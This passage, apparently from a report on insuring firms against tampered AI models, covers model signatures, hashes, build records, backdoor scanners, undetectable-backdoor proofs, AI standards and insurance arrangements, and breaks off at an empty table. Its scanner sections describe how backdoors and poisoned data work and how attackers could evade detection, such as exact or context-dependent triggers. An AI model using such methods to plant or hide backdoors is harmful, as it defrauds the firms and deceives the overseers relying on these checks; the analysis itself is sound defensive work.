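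If the developer of the invoice model had signed it, the altered weights would have failed the final comparison. The attacker could still have deleted the signature and hoped that nobody would insist on one, or signed the altered model under a similar name, much as a researcher once opened a Hugging Face account in another company's name. That signature would be valid, and only a firm that checked who had signed the model would notice. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the checking tool can also be set to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not on the signed list. A firm that used this option could miss an adapter that someone had added.

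Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the change has to sign the new version. Customers of a hosted model have no files to check.

If someone poisons a model before release, a valid signature proves only who released it. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes poisoning through content posted online. A developer whose model was poisoned this way would sign it without knowing.

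There seems to be no public count of how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures. Maruseac and colleagues described the OpenSSF format as ready for use, and their project includes working software for signing and checking. Contributors came from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, among others, but a company can help write a standard without signing all of its models. Sigstore said its software made automatic checks possible on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another model-sharing site, but did not say those sites already ran them. An underwriter who insisted on signatures today might have to turn away firms whose model developers don't provide them. A reasonable substitute is a hash that the developer publishes on its own website, since an attacker would have to alter both the website and the model.

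### Records of how the developer made the model

A signed build record describes how a model was produced. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean's proposal to the signing project, distinguishes such records from bills of materials and from signatures, which help verify that a model is authentic and unchanged. All three can use the same signed format. The project's software doesn't yet seem to produce signed build records, which *Signing ML Artifacts* lists as an aim for future releases.

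A signed build record can still be false, because the signature shows only who issued it. A record that the training system creates automatically is better evidence than one an employee writes a month later, because a dishonest employee would have to tamper with the system to falsify the automatic record.

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI product. According to *Third-Party / Supply Chain AI Risk*, a set of suggested controls, it should at least name the foundation model, its version and provider, describe the source and licence of the fine-tuning data, and list any third-party components. This would help an insurer find policyholders whose purchased software uses the same foundation model. The list is weaker evidence against tampering, because a vendor with an altered copy of a model would list the same name and version as a vendor with a clean copy. Adding the hash of each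 weights file would distinguish the two copies.

Training-data records can show where examples came from, but even a careful buyer may not recognise the harmful ones. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, poisoned examples that looked harmless when tested alone produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

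### Scanning for malicious code and backdoors

A report that a model "passed a security scan" can mean that the scan found no malicious code in the model's files, or that it found no sign of hidden behaviour in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between these two threats. Ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code, so they would find nothing wrong with the invoice model, whose files contain only altered weights.

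Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner works because many backdoored models memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.

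The scanner then looks for phrases that recur in this output and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model put little weight on the rest of the prompt and give answers that are more predictable and differ from what it would otherwise write. The scanner keeps the ten phrases that produce these effects most strongly and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

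| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 |
| Trigger produces insecure computer code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the team had backdoored 45 of the 47 itself. The scanner found the fixed phrase in all 12 altered versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but in only four of six versions of a small model based on Qwen. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

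The team also retested two earlier scanners and found lower detection rates than their inventors had reported. One of them, ICLScan, detected none of the six Qwen-based models. An underwriter should therefore prefer error rates measured by someone other than the scanner's developer, including for Microsoft's scanner.

A clean scan should lower the estimated chance of a backdoor by an amount that depends on the scanner's error rates:

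$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Here p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d is the share of backdoors the scanner detects, and f is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If p is 1%, a clean scan lowers the chance to 0.13% using Microsoft's overall results (d = 87% and f = 0). If the scanner detects only 20% of the backdoors real criminals use, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

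The lower detection rate may be more accurate for the invoice model. Bullwinkel's team tested its candidate triggers on general questions, but a backdoor might work only when the prompt contains an invoice. An invoice model also gives very predictable answers without a trigger, so a switch from "reject" to "approve" might not stand out. Someone would probably have to adapt the scanner to use invoices and count wrong approvals. Bullwinkel's team adds that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet", and it doesn't work on models that customers can reach only over the internet.

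Other recent methods have similar limits. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger by analysing a model's weights without running it. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. Khilar also tested eight models trained to defeat the method. The trigger still left traces in their weights, but it no longer ranked first overall.

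A scan can also raise suspicion without proving that a model has a backdoor. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these phrases set off the backdoor. An underwriter with that result would have good reason to ask for another model, but an insurer would struggle to use the result as proof of a backdoor in a disputed claim.

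IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, spent several years studying backdoored models through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing a model's weights works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power. The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and warns that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Replacing the model after a claim is therefore safer than repairing it.

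Reese and colleagues also found that untampered models can develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that act like backdoors, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. A positive scan therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. This matters because some policies cover accidental errors but exclude malicious acts.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

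The theorem concerns classifiers, models that choose between categories such as "approve" and "reject". Call an honestly trained classifier h and the backdoored one h̃. With the secret key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that receives the opposite answer:

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The two answers are written as +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

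Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result. In the black-box version, the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by making it respond to inputs whose details hide a digital signature, the same tool that lets a firm verify a model file. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

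In the white-box version, the tester sees the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. The proof covers two training methods, random Fourier features and a simple neural network with one hidden layer. For the first method, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve, and for the second, that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the correct data but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that training starts from, so an accurate list of the training data would not reveal the backdoor.

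This white-box proof doesn't cover large language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) later extended the idea to neural networks whose developers scramble their inner workings before release, and to language models, under further assumptions. Neither result shows that criminals use such backdoors. The black-box version is more relevant to insurance because a customer of a hosted invoice model, like the tester in that proof, can only submit inputs and see outputs. No amount of testing by the customer could rule out a backdoor of this kind planted by a dishonest provider. An auditor with access to the files might do better, since the black-box proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can examine the model's workings.

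Each possible defence has drawbacks. A developer could prove mathematically that it had carried out the training correctly, using random numbers supplied by someone else. That would take considerably more computing than the training, and it works only if the customer already knows exactly how to train the model. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

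### Testing and monitoring the whole system

Testers are very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many models recognise more than 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has more than 10²² possibilities. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Many backdoors don't require the exact trigger. In one small model from Bullwinkel's experiments, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. But a firm can't assume that a careful attacker would leave a backdoor so easy to set off.

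A model can also pass its tests and then behave differently once a firm connects it to other software. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that a trigger may depend on a particular tool, a retrieved document or several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify it for use in a payment system. Someone could also plant harmful instructions in the system's stored memory after the firm has scanned the weights. Matsuoka found no public record up to August 2026 of an attack that combined all the steps from a dormant instruction to widespread damage.

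Monitoring can find fraud that earlier tests missed, though often only after the firm has lost some money. The most useful controls don't rely on the model. A payment system could reject any invoice without a matching purchase order, or require a person to approve the first payment to a new supplier. Either rule would probably have stopped many of the false invoices, regardless of the model's output. A firm should run such rules in separate software that the model can't change.

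Matsuoka doesn't treat a model's country of origin as evidence of safety or danger, because someone who later fine-tunes the model or a site that hosts it can also introduce a backdoor. An underwriter who charged more for every model from one country would miss altered copies of models from other countries.

### What the main AI standards ask about provenance

A firm may offer a certificate instead of all this evidence. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks for managing AI risk, but these require little proof of a model's origin.

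| Standard | What it asks about a model's origin | Whom an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | A process for managing AI suppliers, with little technical detail | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Policies and contingency plans for AI from third parties | Nobody, because it is voluntary guidance |
| STAR for AI | Security controls along the AI supply chain | Customers and model providers, under separate guidelines |
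| AIUC-1 | Due diligence on model providers, and a file of model descriptions | The company that offers the AI agent |

Organisations can be certified to ISO 42001, an International Organization for Standardization standard for managing AI. Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 vendor governance* recommends the standard for overseeing AI suppliers. A certificate is evidence that a firm has a process for choosing suppliers, but that process could be to accept whatever suppliers say about their models.

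The generative AI supplement to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework only makes recommendations, although RiskTemplate's *GenAI supply chain risk* (2026) describes it as requiring policies for third-party AI. RiskTemplate's practical suggestions are still useful to an underwriter. They include requiring the vendor to announce changes of foundation model and giving the customer the right to retest the product afterwards. Without these terms, a firm could show an insurer excellent test results for a model that its vendor had since replaced.

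STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, covers model providers most directly. In June 2026, the alliance released its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* for auditors who examine companies that train and distribute models. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps. For a hosted model, such a report may be the best evidence a customer can get, because an auditor can examine controls that the customer never sees. The guidelines don't show whether a particular provider has passed an audit, so the underwriter still has to ask for the report.

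The January 2026 version of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to carry out due diligence on "foundation and upstream model providers", including their security measures. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out this version, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the same requirement. Trout and colleagues' statement that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model providers therefore needs qualifying. A company seeking the certificate has to examine its provider, but the certificate doesn't mean that an auditor has done so.

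None of the 49 controls in that version mentions signatures, hashes or checks for altered weights. The closest ones cover protecting the place where the model runs, keeping descriptions of the company's models and recording who approved changes. The standard's publisher revises it every quarter, so an underwriter should check the latest text. Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to ask for the most recent quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

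AIUC publishes AIUC-1 and also sells AI insurance. It would lose money on claims if the standard were useless, but it also gains customers if companies come to see its certificate as a condition of cover. Three of the people who wrote the comparison, including its lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this and list the standard's disadvantages. Another insurer should still check the certificate against its own claims data before offering a discount for it.

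### Questions for the invoice case

An underwriter considering one of the 400 firms could begin with six questions. A firm that uses a hosted model could answer the last two itself, but would need its provider's help with the first four.

| Question | Document that would answer it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model approves invoices, and what else does it load? | AI bill of materials with a hash for every weights file and adapter | Leave out an adapter, or copy the hash from the developer's website |
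| Is it the file that the developer released? | Record of a signature or hash check on the machine that runs the model | Check a clean copy and run a different one |
| Who has changed the model since, and with what data? | Signed build record for each fine-tuned or compressed version | Write the record afterwards and omit a data supplier |
| Has anyone scanned this exact version for malicious code and backdoors? | Scan reports with the file's hash, the scanner's version and its known error rates | Scan another file, or hide an earlier scan that raised an alarm |
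| Who has checked the supplier's security? | Full audit report, with its date and scope | Show a certificate for a different product or an old version |
| What can the model pay without a person's approval? | Payment-system settings and a log of recent payments | Tighten the limits for the review and loosen them later |

The firm may unknowingly give a false answer. For example, an employee may copy a hash from a website, believing it matches the file on the firm's machine. The insurer's technician could instead calculate the hash on that machine, which would be much harder to fake than a document. The technician could also submit a test invoice from an unknown supplier to see whether the payment system stops it.

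These checks would be too expensive to run on every small policy. An underwriter with time for only one question should ask how much the model can pay without approval. A low limit in the payment system reduces the possible loss even if nobody finds the backdoor.

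## Whether insurance would lead companies to choose safer models

Evidence about a model will change what companies adopt only if insurers act on it. An insurer can refuse cover to firms that use a model it distrusts, or require a control, such as a hash check, as a condition of cover. It can charge firms less if they use a safer model. It can also help and inform customers, for example by warning them that someone has altered a popular model file.

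These four levers work best if the insurer can check the facts, knows how much a safer choice reduces losses, and doesn't lose customers to competitors that ask for less, though some levers depend on these conditions more than others.

| Lever | What the insurer has to check | Does it need a measured effect on losses? | How competitors can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cover | Which model the firm uses | No, strong suspicion is enough | They accept the firm |
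| Making a control a condition | Whether the firm has the control, both at the start and when a loss happens | Some, or the condition is only a cost | They drop the condition |
| Discounting the premium | How careful each firm is, all year | Yes, in dollars | They offer everyone the lower price |
| Giving help and information | Very little | Little | They win over customers whom another insurer has paid to make safer |

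Insurers have tried all four on ordinary cybersecurity, and the best-known attempt came during the ransomware losses of about 2020 to 2022.

### Multi-factor authentication and backups

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Insurers began to demand it as ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly. Some organisations found it nearly impossible to buy cyber insurance, according to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a study by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. Marsh listed 12 controls, including MFA and secured, encrypted and tested backups, and found that a firm missing any one of them was more likely to be turned down.

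Insurers had unusual power at the time, because a firm that one insurer rejected could not easily find another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that US loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to their earlier level. But insurers had also raised their prices, which can lower the loss ratio without making customers any safer. If claims stay at $60 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $150 million, the loss ratio falls from 60% to 40%.

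Marsh McLennan looked for a more direct link. It compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated:

$$\text{signal strength} = \frac{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{no control})}{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{control})}$$

Firms that required MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data had a score of 1.44, which means that if 10% of firms without these controls reported an incident, about 7% of firms with all three would. Individually, the three requirements scored only 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, so a firm with just one of them was not clearly safer than a firm with none.

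Software that keeps security settings in place across a firm's computers scored highest, at 5.58. But 96% of firms already used it, so the score depends heavily on the few that didn't. Installing fixes for serious flaws within a week scored 2.19, and only 24% of firms aimed to do it. Neither was among the three controls that most insurers had been prioritizing.

The study looked only at how often incidents happened, so it didn't test backups, which mainly reduce what an attack costs. It also shows only correlations, and a firm that uses MFA everywhere probably has a better security team too. The data on controls came from the firms themselves.

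A 2025 update found modest effects. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. TechIntelPro reports that phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower chance of a breach. If an insurer pays out 53% of its premiums in claims and believes that this control reduces claims by 9%, it can justify a discount of about 5%, or $950 for a firm that pays $20,000 a year. Few firms would change their systems for that discount, but many would do so to avoid losing their cover.

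### False answers on application forms

A policy condition works only if firms meet it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) to protect its systems, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that MFA protected only the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation within two months, which left it with no cover for the attack.

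Cancellation protected Travelers from the claim, but it came too late to make the manufacturer any safer. The threat of cancellation may make other firms more careful with their answers. It may also lead them to buy a control only so they can say they have it, which appears to achieve little, based on Marsh McLennan's figures.

Firms will give more false answers to questions about AI models, many of them honest mistakes, because they often don't know which model their software contains. In some US states, an insurer can cancel a policy over an important false answer even if the firm believed it was true. An insurer that wants accurate answers should therefore let firms reply "we don't know" and then follow up, instead of using the application form to find grounds for cancelling later.

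### What the critics say

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance has done little to improve security. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that spends more on security pays about the same premium as one that spends less. Insurers ask firms whether they encrypt their data or use multi-factor authentication, but a firm can answer yes even if it encrypts badly or has left some old accounts unprotected. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed incident reports, because people suing the policyholder could obtain them.

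They expect AI insurance to follow the same course, since AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks and data on past losses goes out of date faster. They think only regulation in advance, including compulsory audits and reports of harm, is likely to change much.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Even crude prices can discourage risky activity, because a firm that does more of it pays more.

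The two sides disagree less than it seems. Trout's evidence shows that cyber insurers charge enough in total, and Trout accepts that this does little to show whether they price each customer correctly. For insurance to lead a firm to choose the safer of two models, the insurer must price that firm's risk correctly. If the premium depends only on how many invoices the firm's AI handles, the firm has a reason to automate less but no reason to prefer the safer model.

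Scans would help less with models than with ordinary security. An insurer can see an unprotected login page from outside, but it can't calculate the hash of a model file on a customer's private server.

Falling insurance prices are another problem. Trout argues that insurers have less reason to insist on prevention when they compete hard for customers, and that they have the money and power to do so when cover is scarce. Insurers required customers to use MFA during such a shortage. US prices have since fallen for eight quarters, so an insurer that now demanded signed models could lose business to one that didn't.

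This part of the argument is mostly theory, and nobody seems to have published figures on whether insurers relaxed their MFA requirements as prices fell. The available evidence is weakly against it. Lerner (2026) reports in *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* that Marsh partly credited improved controls for its clients' lower claims, although claims began to rise again late in 2025. However, firms tend to keep MFA once they have installed it, while they can much more easily go back to a cheaper model.

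### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper offers a general theory that helps explain these mixed results. The theory describes when insurance makes harm less likely than it would be without insurance, even though insured people may take less care. Trout works for AIUC, but the company did not fund the research.

The theory has two steps. Something must first be making people too careless even without insurance. For example, a company may be unable to pay for all the damage it could cause, or it may neglect rare disasters. Insurers must then be able to correct this, and gain from doing so. Trout finds that they try harder in certain conditions:

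- the policies are large, with limits of about $100 million or more;
- the insurer specialises in the risk, or its policyholders own it;
- few competitors can benefit from its work on prevention;
- losses follow soon after the careless act;
- reducing harm is cheaper than hiring lawyers to avoid blame.

The firms in the invoice case are a mixed example of the first step. They would lose their own money to false invoices, so they already have a reason to be careful. But unlike an insurer, no firm has a reason to consider how many others use the same model. Trout compares this to fire insurance, where a homeowner ignores the danger to the neighbours' houses, but a company that insures the whole street cares about all of them.

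Most of the firms would fail the second step because they buy small policies from many competing insurers, and a backdoor may stay hidden for years after a firm chooses its model. Criminals can also change their methods once they learn what insurers check.

The theory fits a few large model developers better. Trout concludes that insurers can do the most about catastrophic accidents, and proposes requiring the leading developers to carry cover for specified disasters. A safer model from one of them would protect every firm that uses it, including uninsured firms. But this would do nothing about altered copies that other people distribute.

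### Why firms adopt cheap open-weight models

Insurers would have to compete with strong commercial reasons for choosing a particular model. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) finds that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees' Republican chairmen warn that firms can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, which makes it hard to trace.

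The report examines three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so it is better evidence of why some firms chose these models than of how many did. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

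The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Before then, a Cursor customer could have told an insurer in good faith that it used no Chinese models.

### Country of origin and integrity

An insurer that refused every firm using a Chinese model would reject a firm whose Qwen file matches Alibaba's published hash, while accepting one whose American model had been compressed and uploaded by an unknown person.

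A model's country of origin can still matter, because a government might press a developer to plant a backdoor. Every genuine copy would then contain the backdoor, so a hash check would not detect it. The committees also warn that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. These concerns are a good reason to limit what such a model can do without approval, but an underwriter would have little evidence for setting the size of any surcharge. The same suspicion could apply to models from other countries.

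Some risks do depend directly on a model's origin. The committees note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Either could disrupt a firm's supply of new versions, but wouldn't change the weights it already has.

Government rules could affect these choices more than insurance would. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to establish an AI bill of materials. A contractor whose largest customer is the federal government would change its model to keep that business, whatever its insurer charged.

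### A discount against the cost of switching

Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. A policy with a $10 million limit would cost a firm $5,000 to $50,000 a year, and a 10% discount would save it $500 to $5,000 a year. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. If a firm needed one engineer at $200,000 a year for those six months, it would spend $100,000, and even the largest of these discounts would take 20 years to cover that.

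The new model may also cost more to run. The founder of the startup Lindy said that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's had saved the company millions of dollars, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026). No realistic discount on cyber insurance could make up for losing savings of that size.

But switching is often much cheaper. DoorDash said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. In those uses, a small insurance discount might be enough to make a company choose the safer model if both models cost about the same and work equally well. A discount would also have more influence on a firm that hasn't yet built anything around a model.

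A company has more to lose from being refused cover than from missing a discount. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That overstates the effect on the many small firms that buy no cyber insurance, though some customers and lenders require firms to have it. The broad AI exclusions that insurers have filed give firms no reason to choose a safer model, because they remove cover for safe and unsafe models alike.

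For open-weight models, the most promising condition an insurer can set is one on the copy of the model a firm uses. The firm can check the copy's hash in minutes and keep the model it prefers, with all the savings. Insurers therefore have a better chance of changing where firms get their models, and what firms let those models do, than of changing which models firms choose.

### Too many firms on one vetted model

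In the earlier portfolio, 400 firms are split equally between two models, each with a 1% yearly chance of a compromise. Suppose the insurer persuades all 400 to use one safer, vetted model with a 0.6% yearly chance.

The expected shared loss falls from $1 million to $0.6 million a year. But a compromise now hits 100 firms instead of 50 and still happens more often than once in 200 years, so the capital the insurer needs above its average loss rises from about $51 million to about $96 million. Although each of the 400 firms has moved to a safer model, the charge for the shared risk rises from $13,000 to about $23,000 per firm, before expenses and profit.

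| Arrangement of the 400 firms | Expected shared loss | Capital above the average loss | Yearly charge per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, 1% chance each | $1m | $51m | $13,000 |
| One vetted model, 0.6% chance | $0.6m | $96m | $23,000 |
| Two vetted models, 0.6% chance each | $0.6m | $50m | $12,000 |

Better vetting could eventually make the single model cost less than the original two, but if the insurer sets its capital by the average of the worst 0.5% of years, the chance of a compromise would first have to fall below about 0.3%. A model's popularity could instead raise that chance. If attackers prefer widely used models and doubling the number of users doubles the chance from 0.6% to 1.2%, the expected shared loss becomes $1.2 million, more than before anyone moved.

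Approving two vetted models avoids most of the problem, as the last row shows, but only if they fail independently. If the insurer vets both with the same scanner, both could contain a backdoor that the scanner misses.

### Charging separately for concentration

An insurer could also split the charge for a model into two parts, one based on how likely the model is to be compromised and the other on how many of the insurer's customers already use it. A firm would then get a discount for choosing a safer model and pay more for choosing one that many other customers use.

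Suppose 200 firms use a vetted model with a 0.6% chance of being compromised, and another 200 use a model with a 1% chance. If 100 firms switch to the vetted model, expected claims fall by $1,000 a year for each of them. But 300 firms would then depend on the same model, so the insurer would need about $21 million more capital. At a 10% cost of capital, that is $21,000 a year for each firm that switches. An insurer that offered a discount for the safer model and ignored this concentration would lose money on each firm that switched.

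An insurer can't solve the problem alone, since a firm that dislikes the concentration charge can switch to a competitor that covers fewer users of that model. Switching would spread the firms over more insurers, but just as many firms would depend on the model. A reinsurer that covered all those insurers would still bear part of every claim, so reinsurers have the strongest reason to ask for a concentration charge. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers and reinsurers track AI exposure across their portfolios, and that the Council of Lloyd's do so for its whole market.

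Insurers could set conditions on how firms use their models instead of steering them towards particular ones. Suppose the 400 firms stay on the two original models, but payment limits halve each victim's loss from a backdoor. The expected shared loss falls to $0.5 million, the capital to about $27 million and the charge to less than $6,000 per firm. That is about half the charge for two vetted models, and firms can keep their cheap models.

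## Who would bear losses too large for ordinary policies

Payment limits can reduce the loss from a backdoor, but a compromise of a very widely used model could still cost more than insurers have agreed to pay. The insurance market as a whole could absorb the $128 million lost in the invoice case, where 400 firms lost $320,000 each. If 40,000 firms each lost that much, the total would be $12.8 billion, more than three quarters of the worldwide cyber premiums Swiss Re projects for 2026. Trout and colleagues expect AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They think larger ones would be almost uninsurable without government involvement.

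### Low limits and provider exclusions

Insurers currently protect themselves mainly by offering little cover. The largest specialist AI policies cover up to $50 million, a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need, according to Trout and colleagues. OpenAI has reportedly bought no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS.

Sublimits reduce the insurers' share further. If each of the 40,000 firms had a $50,000 sublimit for losses involving AI, insurers would owe at most $2 billion, and the firms would bear the other $10.8 billion.

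An exclusion for upstream providers' failures would remove even that $2 billion. Trout and colleagues, who recommend such exclusions, warn that insurers can't enforce them without good logs. When a firm's AI system approves a false invoice, the fault may lie in the model, the firm's instructions, the firm's fine-tuning data or a document that the system looked up. An investigator would have to run the same invoice through the model alone and then check the other parts. That requires a record of the input, output, model version and documents. If a backdoor comes to light a year later, the provider may also have retired that version.

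Because the insurer has the burden of proof, missing logs should favour the policyholder, though perhaps only after a long dispute. Trout's team expects few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation. But when many policyholders use the same model, one investigation could help settle thousands of claims.

The exclusion might not apply to the invoice case. The developer released a sound model and someone else altered a copy, so the firms could argue that no provider had failed.

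### Six other arrangements

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for handling losses from a shared foundation model. The table gives their main findings on each arrangement and who would pay, in the order they expect the arrangements to form.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment or action | Who pays | Incentives left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider indemnity | A claim that the provider's contract covers | The provider | Customers must follow the provider's terms |
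| 2. Use of several providers, with contractual promises | An outage, a broken service promise or a failed test of the backup | Mostly the user, which pays for the backup | Good, if the backup really works |
| 3. Captive insurer or mutual pool | Members' claims for AI incidents | The members | Moderate moral hazard; members set their own safety rules |
| 4. Reinsurance pool | Total claims from a named provider's incident | The participating insurers | Moderate moral hazard; insurers may pass on their worst risks |
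| 5. Catastrophe bond | A measurable incident at a provider, or a set level of claims | Investors | Little moral hazard, but payment may not match the loss |
| 6. Government backstop | Official certification and a minimum insured loss | Taxpayers | The most moral hazard, so it needs large deductibles |

Leung's team forecasts this order without giving a scoring method. The first two places are well supported because both arrangements already exist. The other four are judgements, and history gives some reason to doubt that governments would come last. Britain created Pool Re, its terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993, a year after the first of two bombings that drove reinsurers out of the market. The US Congress created its terrorism insurance programme the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One very large AI loss could similarly lead to a government backstop before anyone sells an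 AI catastrophe bond.

### Indemnities and mutual pools

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to reimburse customers for intellectual property claims, but according to CSIS these indemnities do not cover fraud or cyberattacks carried out with AI. Providers usually cap their liability for those losses at a year's fees, so a firm that pays $30,000 a year for a hosted model and loses $320,000 through a backdoor could recover at most $30,000 from the provider.

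A large company can also set up a captive, an insurer it owns to cover its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive sets money aside in advance, but the company still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, for the leading AI developers. It would be modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Members would have a reason to inspect one another and pay for shared safety research, since each would contribute to the others' losses. But there are only a few leading developers, so a single catastrophe could use up most of the pool's money. They also compete with one another, and each would have to let rivals' inspectors examine its security.

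Firms that use AI could form a pool too. Leung and colleagues consider this most plausible in industries whose members have similar AI risks. Similar firms can agree more easily on rules and prices, but they are also more likely to use the same model. If the 400 invoice firms insured one another, all of them could claim at the same time. Such a pool could pay for ordinary mistakes but would have to buy outside protection against a backdoor.

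### Cyber catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also pass part of the losses from a catastrophe to investors by issuing a bond. Investors put money into a trust and receive interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) lists the first eight bonds below, and *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (Artemis, 2025) describes the ninth.

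| Date | Insurer or reinsurer | Size | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
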